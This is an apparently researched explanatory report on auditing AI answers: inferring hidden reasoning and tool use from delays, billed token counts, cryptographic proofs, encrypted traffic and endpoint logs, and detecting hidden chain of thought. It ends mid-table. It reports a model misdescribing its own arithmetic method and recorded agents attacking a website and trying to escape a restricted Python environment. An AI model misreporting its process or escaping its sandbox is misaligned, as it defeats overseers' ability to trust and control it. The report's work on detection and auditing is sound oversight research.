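The experiment can't establish that the tools caused the extra time. The recorded times run from the start of an attempt to its end, so they include model serving and scheduling as well as tool execution. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that server load and the number of simultaneous requests were not fully matched. In another of their comparisons, on 198 difficult science questions, Gemma-4-31B-IT generated more output when working through a harness called ZeroClaw than in the Direct condition, yet finished sooner.

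Nor do tools generally make answers slower. Zhou and colleagues also compared 6,848 matched attempts per system, across nine combinations of model and benchmark:

| Time per attempt, in seconds | Direct | OpenClaw | OpenCode | ZeroClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 682.7 | 576.8 | 530.9 | 513.3 |
| Median | 429.2 | 265.4 | 217.1 | 259.3 |
| 90th percentile | 1,124.2 | 1,635.4 | 1,450.2 | 1,189.5 |

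The model alone was slower than all three harnesses, both on average and at the median. This may be partly because running a short program can replace a long written calculation, although some agents also finished quickly because they stopped early. The harnesses took longer only among the slowest attempts. A seven-minute wait would have been more typical of the model working alone, so someone who treated long waits as a sign of tool use would often have been wrong on these tasks.

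### Recalled sums and counted sums

Psychologists inferred mental processes from response times long before anyone timed a language model, and they also had trouble with averaging those times. According to the min model of children's arithmetic, a child adds two numbers by starting from the larger and counting up by the smaller. Siegler gives the example of 3 + 6, where the child thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". The time taken should rise in a straight line with the smaller number, and studies in Europe and North America confirmed this for both groups and individual children.

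The psychologist Robert Siegler nevertheless concluded that the model was wrong. In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), he timed young children as they added and asked how they had reached each answer. When he averaged all the trials, the times rose with the smaller number, as in the earlier studies. But the children had sometimes counted and sometimes recalled the answer. Rahman (2025), in *Large Language Models in Numberland*, cites this work as evidence that children use at least five strategies and change how often they use each one as they learn.

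An invented example shows how the average can mislead. Suppose a child takes 1 second to recall a sum, or 1 second plus 1 more for every step when counting, and does each half the time. If the smaller number is n, the average time is

½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + n) = 1 + n/2

The averages form a straight line, as the min model predicts, and suggest that the child always counts at half a second per step. For 3 + 6, the average is 2.5 seconds, but the child always took either 1 second or 4.

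Average delays can mislead when a language model reasons on only some requests. Suppose a service answers half of its requests after 1 second with no hidden reasoning and the other half after 21 seconds with 2,000 hidden tokens. The average delay is 11 seconds, which at 100 tokens a second suggests about 1,000 hidden tokens per answer, though no answer used that many. Medians can mislead too. If the service reasons on 60% of requests, the median falls among the slow replies, and the direct answers can't be detected from it. Such mixtures occur in practice, since some Claude models skip their thinking on easy requests. For the same reason, GPT-5's median delay of 5.3 seconds at low effort doesn't mean that the model reasoned in every run.

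Observers should therefore keep the delay of each run and look at the whole distribution before averaging. They can ask a model the same question forty times in separate conversations, which Siegler couldn't do with a child, who would start to remember the answer. But two clusters of delays don't prove that the model used two methods, since a cache that works only some of the time would also produce them. Siegler could compare each delay with the child's own account. A model's account is a poor substitute, as Claude's false description of carrying the one in 36 + 59 suggests, so each run needs some other label, such as an execution log or a hidden token count. If the reported count is zero for the fast runs and about 2,000 for the slow ones, a mixture of direct and reasoned answers becomes much more likely than an unreliable cache.

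## Auditing the number of hidden reasoning tokens

API customers can usually read the hidden token count in the usage record, which the provider returns with each reply and uses for billing. For the ship problem that Wang and colleagues used as an example, the customer paid for 2,624 hidden tokens and 326 visible ones, a ratio of about eight to one. Other fields count prompt, cached and audio tokens, but none counts tool calls.

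Providers charge for hidden tokens because the model generates them in the same way as visible ones. In documentation that Wang and colleagues quoted in 2025, OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output, and Google charges for the sum of output and thinking tokens. The practice continued in June 2026, when Akimitsu received a six-token answer from GPT-5.5 and a bill that included 29 reasoning tokens.

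The customer can count the visible tokens but never receives the hidden text, so the answer would look the same if the provider had generated 1,500 hidden tokens and reported 2,624. Even visible text has no unique count, because it can often be split into tokens in several ways. The number 482913, for example, could be two tokens or six. According to *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a trusted auditor with access to the model needs about 70 queries to reliably detect a provider that misreports such counts.

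An inflated count could make a direct answer look as if the model had reasoned first. Undercounting is less likely where customers pay by the token, since the provider would lose money. A reported zero is therefore more believable than a large number. This applies only if the provider reports hidden tokens, because a missing field doesn't show that the count was zero.

### Reasoning models that returned no hidden tokens

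The hidden token count for a request is much better evidence of whether the model reasoned than the kind of model that answered. Before the main economics experiment, Akimitsu labelled some models as capable of reasoning and piloted them with plain calls, which leave the reasoning setting untouched. Several returned no hidden tokens, while a few others returned many thousands. The labels were Akimitsu's own, so the mismatch doesn't show that the providers misdescribed their models. The gateway's list of supported settings was no better a guide, because almost every current model accepts a reasoning setting, including models that don't reason by default.

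For the main study, Akimitsu classified thirty-eight models using documentation, gateway data and test calls. Seventeen, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek R1, returned hidden tokens by default. Sixteen, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, could use hidden reasoning but didn't on plain calls. The other five had no reasoning mode. When Akimitsu asked Claude Opus 4.7 for 2 + 2, the reported count of hidden tokens was zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 188 hidden tokens on a one-sentence request for recent news before declining to answer.

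The length of the visible answer can mislead readers about whether it was direct. When asked for an explanation, GPT-5.5 often returned a single word or number after several hundred hidden tokens, so these short answers were not direct. The Claude Opus models wrote out their steps in the answer and returned no hidden tokens, so their long answers were direct if no tool ran and there was no earlier draft.

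Customers can roughly check a low hidden-token count by limiting output tokens. In the pilot, Akimitsu set the limit at 8,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it before finishing its answer on three of six calls, because its hidden reasoning counted towards the limit. If a customer sets the limit for such a model at 100 and still gets a complete answer, the model should have generated fewer than 100 hidden tokens. The check works only if the provider enforces the limit and counts hidden tokens towards it. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent returned more than 20,000 tokens on some calls and still finished normally.

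Documentation can also mislead a customer about tools. xAI's API reference lists live search as the default for Grok models. Akimitsu sent Grok 4.20 the same question about current events through the gateway with search on, off and unset. All three times, Grok gave the refusal that the prompt had specified for a model without live data. The gateway had apparently dropped or changed the setting. The test covered only one question and one model, but a customer who relied on xAI's documentation would have wrongly assumed that Grok could use search for these answers.

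### Ten short attempts or one long chain

A token count contains no information about the order in which the model generated the tokens. Suppose a usage record reports 5,000 hidden tokens and the model generates 100 tokens a second in each attempt. Leaving aside the other parts of the delay, such as queues and tools, at least four processes fit the count:

| Process | Hidden tokens | Generation time |
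|---|---|---|
| One chain of 5,000 tokens | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| Ten attempts of 500 tokens, one after another | 5,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two rounds of five parallel attempts, 500 tokens each | 5,000 | 10 seconds |
| Ten parallel attempts of 500 tokens | 5,000 | 5 seconds |

Dividing the count by the delay gives a minimum for the number of attempts running at once:

attempts in parallel ≥ hidden tokens ÷ (tokens per second × delay in seconds)

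For the last row, this is 5,000 ÷ (100 × 5), or 10. An observer who knows only that the model can't exceed 200 tokens a second can conclude that at least five attempts ran in parallel, provided the token count is accurate. If the count may be inflated, a single attempt of 500 tokens billed as 5,000 would produce the same record and the same delay.

An auditor can therefore use token count and delay together to detect iterative reconstruction only when the attempts run in parallel, because ten successive attempts and one long chain match on both measures. The distinction between successive attempts and a single chain is also blurry, since one chain of 5,000 tokens may contain several drafts and corrections.

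The audit would also miss parallel attempts if the provider reported only the one it selected. The token count would then be 500 and the delay 5 seconds, the same as for one short chain. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent would be a good model to test because Akimitsu describes it as orchestration over a base model and it averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer in the pilot. If it finished much faster than one attempt could generate that many tokens, the count probably covers several attempts.

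### How CoIn checks a count

All of this depends on an honest count of the hidden reasoning tokens. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose *CoIn* (short for "Counting the Invisible"), a way for an outside auditor to check that count without reading the full reasoning.

The provider first divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then converts each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The auditor chooses the embedding model. Each token's fingerprint combines its own embedding with that of its block.

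Next, the provider commits to the fingerprints by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The provider sends the root to the auditor. Any later change to a fingerprint would change the root, so the provider can't alter its submission once the audit begins.

For the ship problem, the 2,624 tokens would fill eleven blocks, the last only partly, and the tree would have 4,096 places because its size must be a power of two. By default, the user starts with three or four randomly chosen blocks (30%) and samples 10% of the tokens in each, or about 26 per full block. For every sampled token, the provider supplies the fingerprint and the twelve neighbouring hashes that lead from it to the root. The auditor recomputes the root and checks that it matches. A provider that had committed to only 2,000 fingerprints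 would have no genuine fingerprint to supply for token 2,500.

A provider could still pass this test by adding filler to the reasoning before it builds the tree, so CoIn also tests relevance. One small neural network scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and another scores how well the block fits the visible answer. The auditor combines the scores into a verdict. If it is unfavourable, the user opens another block, and the audit continues until the scores pass or no blocks remain. If the blocks run out before the scores pass, the auditor flags the provider, and the user can ask the provider to justify the charge by disclosing the reasoning.

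### What the 94.7% measures

Sun, Wang and colleagues report an average detection rate of up to 94.7% when the provider has added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. That figure comes from the better of two methods for combining the scores. At that ratio, the provider would report 10,496 hidden tokens on the ship problem instead of 2,624. When only 10% of the tokens were fabricated, the detection rate was 40.1%.

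The researchers point out that a provider has less to gain from inflating token counts slightly. But a 10% overcharge on every request still adds up, and repeated audits would help detect it. If each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of detecting the forgery, five audits would have a 92% chance of detecting it at least once.

Repeated audits also create more false alarms. Tested separately, the network that compares blocks with answers misclassified 12.1% of genuine samples, and the one that compares tokens with blocks misclassified 17.1%. The full audit is more lenient because an honest provider can open further blocks. Some false alarms are probably unavoidable, since models' reasoning includes ideas that don't contribute to the answer. Another language model, given the text of genuine blocks that had failed the relevance test, also judged 36.7% of them to be fabricated.

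The customer has to trust the auditor. The provider does too, because auditing an honest response typically exposes about 40% of the block embeddings and less than 4% of the tokens. When the researchers tried to rebuild the hidden text from these embeddings and tokens on 100 mathematics samples, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording.

The customer also has to trust that the model generated the submitted tokens while answering, because the Merkle tree only fixes what the provider submitted. The relevance test makes crude filler riskier, but it can't prove where the tokens came from either. CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, so a customer can't use it alone.

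### Predicting the count from the question and answer

Wang and colleagues' PALACE system uses a language model to predict the hidden token count from the prompt and the visible answer. The auditor compares the prediction with the reported count and flags a large difference. This method doesn't require the provider to build a tree for each request.

To train the predictor, the provider supplies examples that contain a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. In their experiments, the researchers used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it. They first trained small Qwen and Llama models, with one to three billion parameters, on general questions. They then used reinforcement learning to produce specialised versions for particular fields, with the reward

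reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted count − true count| ÷ true count)

If the true count is 2,624, a prediction of 2,000 scores about 0.76, and any prediction of 5,248 or more scores 0. For each new prompt, a separate classifier selects the version for mathematics, programming, medicine or general reasoning.

The researchers count a prediction as correct if it is within 33% of the true number, so for 2,624 tokens, any prediction from about 1,760 to 3,490 is correct. When each method made one prediction, PALACE was the most accurate of the methods they compared in all four fields. In their mathematics example it was right 63.81% of the time, while no other method reached 50%. If an auditor flagged every mathematics answer where PALACE's prediction differed from the reported number by more than 33%, they would flag roughly 36% of the answers from an honest provider.

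PALACE can estimate only how much reasoning is typical for a given kind of question and answer, so better accuracy would not make it a test of what happened on one request. If a model answers the same question twice in the same words, once after 500 hidden tokens and once after 5,000, PALACE receives the same input both times and cannot tell the runs apart. When Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same prompt twice, both final answers gave the same correct value, but the hidden token counts differed by about 13%.

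PALACE is particularly unsuited to recognising direct answers. All its training examples contain reasoning, and its reward formula divides by the true token count, so the reward is undefined when that count is zero. If a model skipped its reasoning on a problem that usually takes 2,000 tokens, PALACE would probably still predict a number near 2,000, and an accurate report of zero would look suspicious.

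Predictions of token counts are more useful when averaged over many requests. If the errors are independent, average out to zero and have a standard deviation of 40%, then over 400 requests of similar length the standard error of the average is 40% ÷ √400, or 2%, so inflation of 10% would stand out. But if the predictor is consistently 10% too low for a new kind of question, an honest provider will appear to be inflating its counts, and a larger sample will make the evidence look stronger.

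Both systems have a weakness in that they rely on evidence supplied by the provider. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CoIn, PALACE and a statistical auditor. They found that a dishonest provider could overstate its token counts and still pass all three because it controlled the evidence they checked.

### Proving that the computation took place

Verifiable computation addresses this weakness by linking the count to the model's run. In one approach, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that signs a statement identifying the program it ran. In another, the provider produces a cryptographic proof that a particular calculation gave the stated result, and an auditor can check the proof without redoing the calculation.

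*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted hardware causes a slowdown of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips, and that many providers use hardware without this feature. Cryptographic proofs of a whole model run require far more computation. Existing proof systems also restrict the model to integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on providers' chips.

IMMACULATE reduces the work of auditing by checking only a few requests. The provider commits in advance to the model it claims to run. While answering each request, it also commits to the scores the model gave the possible next tokens at every step. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic and asks for proof only after the replies arrive, so the provider doesn't know in advance which requests will be checked and can't handle only those honestly.

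Two runs of the same model can differ slightly because chips round numbers, so the proof doesn't require an exact match. It measures how far the committed scores are from those of a full-precision reference model that picks the same token at each step. Small, stable differences are consistent with rounding, while using a cheaper model or padding the token count should produce larger ones.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the number of checks with a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that catches only 1% of dishonest responses, with no false alarms. To have a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once, the auditor needs

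ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.10 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

For a service that handles billions of requests a day, this is a tiny share, and the prototype slowed the server by only about 1%. If the provider cheated on 1% of requests, the auditor would need about 30,000 requests. Passing such an audit is evidence that a provider is generally honest, but it doesn't show whether the count on a particular customer's request was accurate unless that request was audited.

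*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes TokenProv, which covers every model call in an agent's work. In the paper's example, a user authorises at most two calls, one to draft a summary of a report and one to check it. The harness might add a third call, or a gateway between the harness and the provider might bill one call twice and leave out the other, and a total on an invoice could hide either problem.

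In TokenProv, the user first signs an authorisation that includes limits on calls and spending. Each call has its own identifier, and both parties sign each handoff, from the harness to the gateway and from the gateway to the provider. The provider's receipt counts reasoning tokens separately from other tokens, and trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof links these counts to the run. The auditor then checks that every call the provider accepted has exactly one receipt.

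An observer can learn much more about how an answer was made from these records than from a total. If a harness makes ten calls of 500 tokens each, the records show ten calls, while a single chain of 5,000 tokens appears as one. The observer still couldn't distinguish drafts that the model writes and revises within one call from any other reasoning.

The prototype with signed receipts ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of normal speed across five models, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 fraudulent queries in one set of tests. The proofs are less well tested. Du and colleagues measured the saving from postponing them by replaying just eight calls, with proofs of limited scope. The guarantee covers only calls for which the auditor has authenticated records, so the auditor would not notice a call that left none.

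### Overcharging in practice

None of these studies found a major provider inflating its hidden token counts. The researchers who tested CoIn and PALACE created the false counts themselves, using reasoning from open models. The lack of detected cases is little evidence of how common misreporting is, because outsiders can't audit OpenAI or Google in these ways without their cooperation.

API gateways are companies that resell access to other providers' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-4o through ten gateways and compared each bill with the gateway's published prices. Eight charged the expected amount, and the other two overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%. The test provides no information about hidden token counts because GPT-4o does no hidden reasoning.

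The comparison could also miss an inflated count, because Lin and colleagues calculated the expected bill from the token usage each gateway reported. One of the eight gateways with a matching bill reported 365,097 output tokens, while OpenAI's own API reported 201,060 for the same questions. The gateway's answers may have been longer, or some may have come from another model. But the billing gap would also have been zero if the gateway had invented the extra tokens and charged its published price for them.

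Substituting one model for another also affects any comparison with reference runs. A classifier recognised 97.1% of GPT-5's responses from OpenAI's API but only 13.1% of the responses that one gateway sold as GPT-5. A customer who measured hidden token counts or delays on OpenAI's API and used them as a reference for that gateway might well be comparing two different models.

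## Recognising tool use in encrypted network traffic

Token counts and bills come from the provider or a gateway. A customer who trusts neither can get some evidence from network traffic, without the cooperation of either. Encryption hides the text but not each packet's size, direction, time or destination. Before connecting to a website, a computer also normally looks up the site's numerical address by name, and observers can often read these lookups. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the destinations but leaves the sizes, directions and times visible.

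Anyone on the route can record this information. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists local eavesdroppers, internet providers and the operators of equipment along the way. An office's network administrator can record it too.

### Matching packets to an agent's log

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to find out how much such an observer can infer about what an agent is doing. They recorded 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, which included answering factual questions, fixing bugs and attacking a deliberately vulnerable website. The agents were Claude Code with three models, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

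For each run, the researchers saved the timestamped packets and a timestamped log of the model calls, tool calls and tool outputs. They sorted the packets by arrival time and cut the stream wherever the log showed the start of a new step. If a connection stayed open across several steps, they assigned each packet to the step in which it arrived. They then used a language model to label what the agent was doing in each segment, based on the log. They sorted the 40,049 labelled segments into 47 groups of similar actions, such as "search", "browser fetch" and "code creation".

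In one question-answering run, the agent set up the task, searched the web, fetched a page, searched again and wrote its answer. The log shows where each step begins, but an administrator with only the packets would have to guess. The classifiers received traffic already split into steps using the log, so the accuracy figures for individual actions come from an easier problem than the administrator's.

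### A fetched page and a delegated search

Claude Code handles the two web tools in that run differently. It fetches pages through the user's machine, which looks up the website's address and downloads the content, but it delegates searches to the model provider. Li and colleagues found that traffic during a search therefore consists mostly of communication with the model. If Claude Code had done the example run, an administrator would probably have noticed the fetch but could have mistaken both searches for ordinary model use.

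What an observer on the user's side can detect depends mainly on where the tool runs:

| Where the tool runs | Examples | What the user's network carries |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's machine, contacting other servers | Fetching a page, installing a package | Address lookups, connections to those servers, downloads |
| On the user's machine, without using the network | Running a local calculation, reading a file | A pause, then another request to the model |
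| On the provider's servers | A delegated search, a hosted calculator | Mostly ordinary model traffic, perhaps with a pause |

The page fetch and the delegated search come from the ANT recordings, and the rest follows from how harnesses work. For example, after a local calculation the harness has to send the result to the model, so the observer sees another request. A harness that asks the model to revise a draft also sends another request, so an extra request doesn't prove that a tool ran.

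Results on the dataset's malicious tasks partly support the distinction between the first two rows. Four classifiers recognised nearly all the runs in which an agent attacked a website, but none of those in which it wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted Python environment. The website attacks produced distinctive traffic, while traffic from the other two tasks looked much like that from normal programming. Some other classifiers did fairly well on all three tasks, so local work can also affect the traffic, though much less obviously.

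A connection to a new website during an answer is good evidence of a tool call if the observer knows that the agent opened it. Seeing no such connection is weak evidence against tool use, since the tool may have run locally or on the provider's servers. Even when the machine fetches a page, it may not look up the site's address if it still has the address stored from a recent visit.

### Classifying 47 kinds of action

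The researchers tested thirteen existing classifiers, most of them designed to recognise websites or types of traffic. In the first relevant test, the classifiers sorted whole runs into five scenarios, such as general questions, scientific questions and operating an application. The best classified 72.7% of the 209 test runs correctly and the worst 43.1%. Always choosing the most common scenario would have scored 34.4%.

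The classifiers mostly confused general and scientific questions. Across all thirteen classifiers, 35.1% of predictions for scientific runs were "general questions". In both scenarios, the agent retrieves information and writes an answer, and traffic to the model makes up a similar share of the total (57% and 59%).

Individual actions were harder to recognise. Eight classifiers sorted 2,101 test segments into the 47 groups with 35.5% to 46.2% accuracy. Always answering "search" would have given 25.1% accuracy. For each classifier, 91% to 96% of correct answers came from the ten most common groups, which contained 72% of the segments.

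Searches and fetches were both common, and the classifiers sometimes confused them. In one set of results, 37 of 204 fetches were classified as searches, while 35 of 527 searches were classified as fetches and 38 as API queries. There is no separate group for writing the final answer, although "answer synthesis" appears as a label in the example run, so the study doesn't show how well traffic distinguishes writing an answer from using a tool.

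The low scores probably understate what an administrator could learn about tool use. Li and colleagues grouped the labels by meaning, so "search" may include both searches run by the provider and searches the agent sent directly to a website. They also hid the server addresses from the classifiers to stop them from memorising destinations, but an administrator can usually see those addresses. It should be easier to tell just whether the agent contacted anything besides its model, though the study didn't test this.

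### Hosted agents and text-only replies

Traffic to the model can itself contain clues. Eight of the classifiers recognised scenarios an average of 5.6 percentage points more accurately when trained on model traffic alone than when trained on all the traffic. It may therefore be possible to detect the use of tools on remote servers from the timing of the model's replies.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied encrypted traffic between users and hosted agents. In one example, a web search produced one burst of packets during retrieval and another during the summary. An agent that made a diagram through a slow outside service first sent a text description, then sent nothing for a long time. Traffic from a text-only conversation flowed much more evenly.

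The AgentPrint system counts packets and bytes in short time slices and feeds the counts to a neural network. It classified five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.924, where F1 combines precision and recall and 1 is perfect. It also identified which of 50 agents was in use with 86.7% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.866.

These scores are far higher than those for ANT's 47 actions, but the tests are too different to compare directly. AgentPrint had to distinguish only five behaviours, and the researchers designed prompts to trigger each agent's main function because ordinary questions often led to generic exchanges with few distinctive patterns. An agent for writing emails, for instance, may answer a casual health question without using its special functions. Recognising the agent then would not show that it had used a tool.

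A pause in a single reply may not indicate tool use, because hidden reasoning and busy servers also cause delays. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillWatermark* that encrypted traffic alone is not enough to distinguish a model's reasoning phase from its answer phase.

Text-only replies also vary widely. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues includes 60,000 of them, from ten models that each received 60 prompts in 100 sessions. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the share of each model's replies identified correctly, averaged across the models. The typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds, depending on the model.

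The kind of question also affected the traffic. Given only the replies to prompts it had not seen in training, a classifier identified the correct prompt category out of six 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. (The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, without explaining the difference.) The classifier most often confused programming with mathematics. An observer who notices an unusual rhythm therefore has to consider whether the model or question changed before concluding that a tool ran. All the models ran on the researchers' own server, so these results may not apply to commercial services, which have other customers and changing loads.

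### A different agent or network

A classifier trained on one agent may fail on another, and these results give little evidence otherwise. Li and colleagues randomly split each task's runs into training and test sets, so both sets covered the same tasks. The 3,114 runs came from only 659 distinct problems, nearly five runs per problem, so many test runs probably repeated a problem from training. The researchers didn't test the classifiers on any agent, task or network absent from the training data.

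The September 2026 benchmark also contains a harder test, which covers recognising kinds of task rather than individual tools. Teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task over several thousand runs (2,838 according to the abstract, 3,970 according to the main text). In some teams the agents communicated directly with one another, while in others a central planner coordinated them. A classifier trained and tested on the same arrangement recognised the task 83% of the time. When trained on one arrangement and tested on the other, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

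All the teams used the same small Llama model, so changing how the agents worked together was enough to cause this drop. The accuracy of recognising the model also fell, from 93.2% to 69.5%, when Pouryousef and colleagues added instructions before and after each prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they studied a limited set of agents and leave open how well the patterns generalise to others.

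An administrator using a classifier should therefore train it on logged runs of the same agent on the same network, and retest it whenever the agent or model changes. Connections to outside websites will probably generalise better than a learned timing pattern, because any agent that fetches a page from the user's machine has to make one. However, it is difficult to tell which program made the connection.

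### Which program opened the connection

In the ANT recordings, each task ran in its own virtual network, which kept out traffic from other tasks. On an ordinary laptop, the browser, email and software updates also look up addresses and download data. Someone watching the network can see that the laptop contacted a website, but not whether the agent or the browser did.

Records on the laptop itself can show whether a program used tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains how to find AI agents that employees use without approval. Windows keeps a table that links each open connection to the program that owns it, and a logging tool called Sysmon can record programs starting, making connections and looking up addresses. Such records might show that a Python program connected to Anthropic's API and then started a command shell. They can also reveal local tools that never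 use the network.

Canale and Soulis's software, Agent Detector, takes a snapshot of this information and looks for a program that communicates with a language model and runs shells. The first condition matters because ordinary automation scripts also run shells and connect to websites. In a test with twelve synthetic agents, the researchers included "behavioural twins", which did the same things as agents but connected to a service other than an AI model. Two detection rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of the five repetitions.

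The test was small, ran on one workstation, and measured whether an agent was present, not whether it used a tool for a particular answer. Snapshots are poorly suited to detecting such tool use because they can miss short events. An agent that worked intermittently appeared in only about one scan in three. When several services share an address, the software also needs the name from a recent lookup, which Windows keeps for only one to five minutes. Continuous Sysmon logs would be better for matching a program to an answer, but Canale and Soulis did not evaluate them.

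Some tools are also hard to see in endpoint records. If an agent edits files or makes web requests within its own process, it starts no shell for the rule to detect. Tools that run on the provider's servers start no process on the laptop, so an observer who combines endpoint and network records can still miss a search delegated to those servers.

### Inferring a user's occupation

Methods that detect tools from traffic can also reveal information about the tools' users. Zhang and colleagues inferred a person's occupation, from twelve broad categories, based on the agents the person appeared to use over time. The right category was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users in occupations with high exposure to language models, and for 58.9% across all occupations. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time. In a smaller study based on the preferences of 49 real users,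 the figure was 69.1%. The researchers warn that repeated use of a diagnostic agent could also reveal a medical condition.

Services can make such inferences harder by padding packets, sending text in batches or adding dummy traffic, though these measures reduce speed or use more bandwidth. They would also weaken an auditor's evidence of tool use. Hiding packet sizes alone would not be enough to prevent these inferences. Without any information about data volume, Pouryousef and colleagues could still identify a team's task 54.0% to 58.7% of the time from features such as timing and pauses.

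Endpoint monitoring also reduces privacy, because it records which programs a person runs and when. Agent Detector limits this by not reading prompts or file contents, and it notifies the user when it finds an unapproved agent. A company that only wants to know whether its own agent used a tool can avoid most of this monitoring by keeping the harness's execution log.

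## Comparing an answer with known direct and step-by-step answers

Observers without an execution log can get two reference answers by asking the same model the same question, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to work step by step. They can then check which one the ordinary answer resembles more. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a number, the Hidden CoT Detection Score. CoT, or chain of thought, is reasoning that a model writes out in steps.

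The researchers used three prompts for each question. In the step-by-step prompt, they asked the model to show its reasoning and then give a final answer. In the direct prompt, they asked for one line containing only the answer, with no explanation or equations. The neutral prompt had only a standard opening, which described the model as a helpful assistant, followed by the question. The score is positive when the neutral answer is closer to the step-by-step answer and negative when it is closer to the direct one.

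### Six features and two distances

The score combines six features of each answer. Two of them use entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible token. If one token has a probability of 100%, the entropy is 0. If two tokens have 50% each, it is 1 bit.

| Feature | Calculation | What an observer needs |
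|---|---|---|
| Time per token | Generation time divided by the number of output tokens | A clock and a token count |
| Mean entropy | Average entropy over the answer's tokens | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Entropy slope | Slope of a straight line through the entropies of successive tokens | The same probabilities |
| Paraphrase consistency | Share of reworded questions that get the same answer as the original | The ability to ask more questions |
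| Distraction sensitivity | Accuracy on the original question minus accuracy with an irrelevant sentence added | The ability to ask more questions, and the correct answer |
| Intervention sensitivity | How much more accuracy falls when researchers switch off the internal activity behind the most influential written steps than when they do so for another step | Access to the model's internals |

An outsider can measure time per token, paraphrase consistency and distraction sensitivity. Some APIs return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which would let an outsider roughly estimate entropy in the visible text. Only someone who runs the model can measure intervention sensitivity.

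Because the features have different units, the researchers converted them to z-scores. For each model and set of questions, they subtracted a feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation. They then treated the six z-scores as the coordinates of a point and measured straight-line distances:

D(a, b) = √(Σ (aⱼ − bⱼ)²)

score = D(neutral, direct) − D(neutral, step-by-step)

If a feature was missing, they scaled up the distance to compensate. The score for a model is the average over all questions.

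An invented example with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose the neutral answer is at (1.0, 0.5), the direct answer at (−1.0, −0.5) and the step-by-step answer at (1.2, 0.9):

D(neutral, direct) = √(2.0² + 1.0²) = 2.24

D(neutral, step-by-step) = √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45

score = 2.24 − 0.45 = 1.79

The score measures only which answer is closer. If the neutral answer were at (3.0, 2.0), it would be further from both others, but the score would rise to 4.72 − 2.11 = 2.61. An answer that resembles neither reference can therefore score higher than one that closely resembles the step-by-step answer, so an observer should check both distances as well as the difference.

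### 575 tokens after an instruction not to reason

The comparison works only if the direct condition produces direct answers. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, Instruct, which Qwen trained to follow instructions, and Thinking, which writes a block of reasoning before its answer. They first gave both versions 500 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With the direct prompt, Instruct wrote a mean of 24 tokens per reply and Thinking wrote 575. The limit of 1,024 tokens per reply probably lowered Thinking's mean.

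The main reason is the conversation format. According to Qwen's model card, this version supports only thinking mode, and its chat template opens a reasoning block automatically. The model therefore begins every reply inside that block, whatever the user asks for. The direct prompt also included a command to turn thinking off, but this version has no other mode.

To make the model answer directly, the researchers began its reply with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and the marker that closes the reasoning block, so the first token the model generated belonged to the answer. With the block closed this way, Thinking's answers had a median length of 6 tokens. The technique comes from *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025). *AdaptThink* (2025) uses a simpler version that leaves the block empty.

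Closing the reasoning block does not always stop a model from reasoning. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that models can recover their reasoning steps even after someone closes the block for them. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes some models that resume reasoning and close the block again, and others that resume without closing it. Singh and colleagues needed the direct prompt as well, because with the block closed and a neutral prompt, Thinking still wrote a median of 1,012 tokens on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

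They closed the block in the neutral condition too, because leaving the neutral reply untouched reversed the expected order of the scores. Thinking scored +2.15 on single-step arithmetic such as 8 × 6 and only +1.02 on GSM8K. Closing the block in both conditions changed these scores to +1.17 and +2.37, which is the expected order, but the neutral condition no longer showed what a user would normally get from Thinking.

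### Scores on word problems and control tasks

Several of the features depend on answer length, which ranged from a few tokens to several thousand. To adjust for this, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicted each feature from the logarithm of the token count. They then calculated the score from the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values.

They also included two control tasks, single-step sums and factual lookups (such as "How many states are in the US?"), which need no multi-step reasoning. The table gives the scores for their main system, with 50 questions per task.

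| Task | Thinking, unadjusted | Thinking, adjusted | Instruct, unadjusted | Instruct, adjusted |
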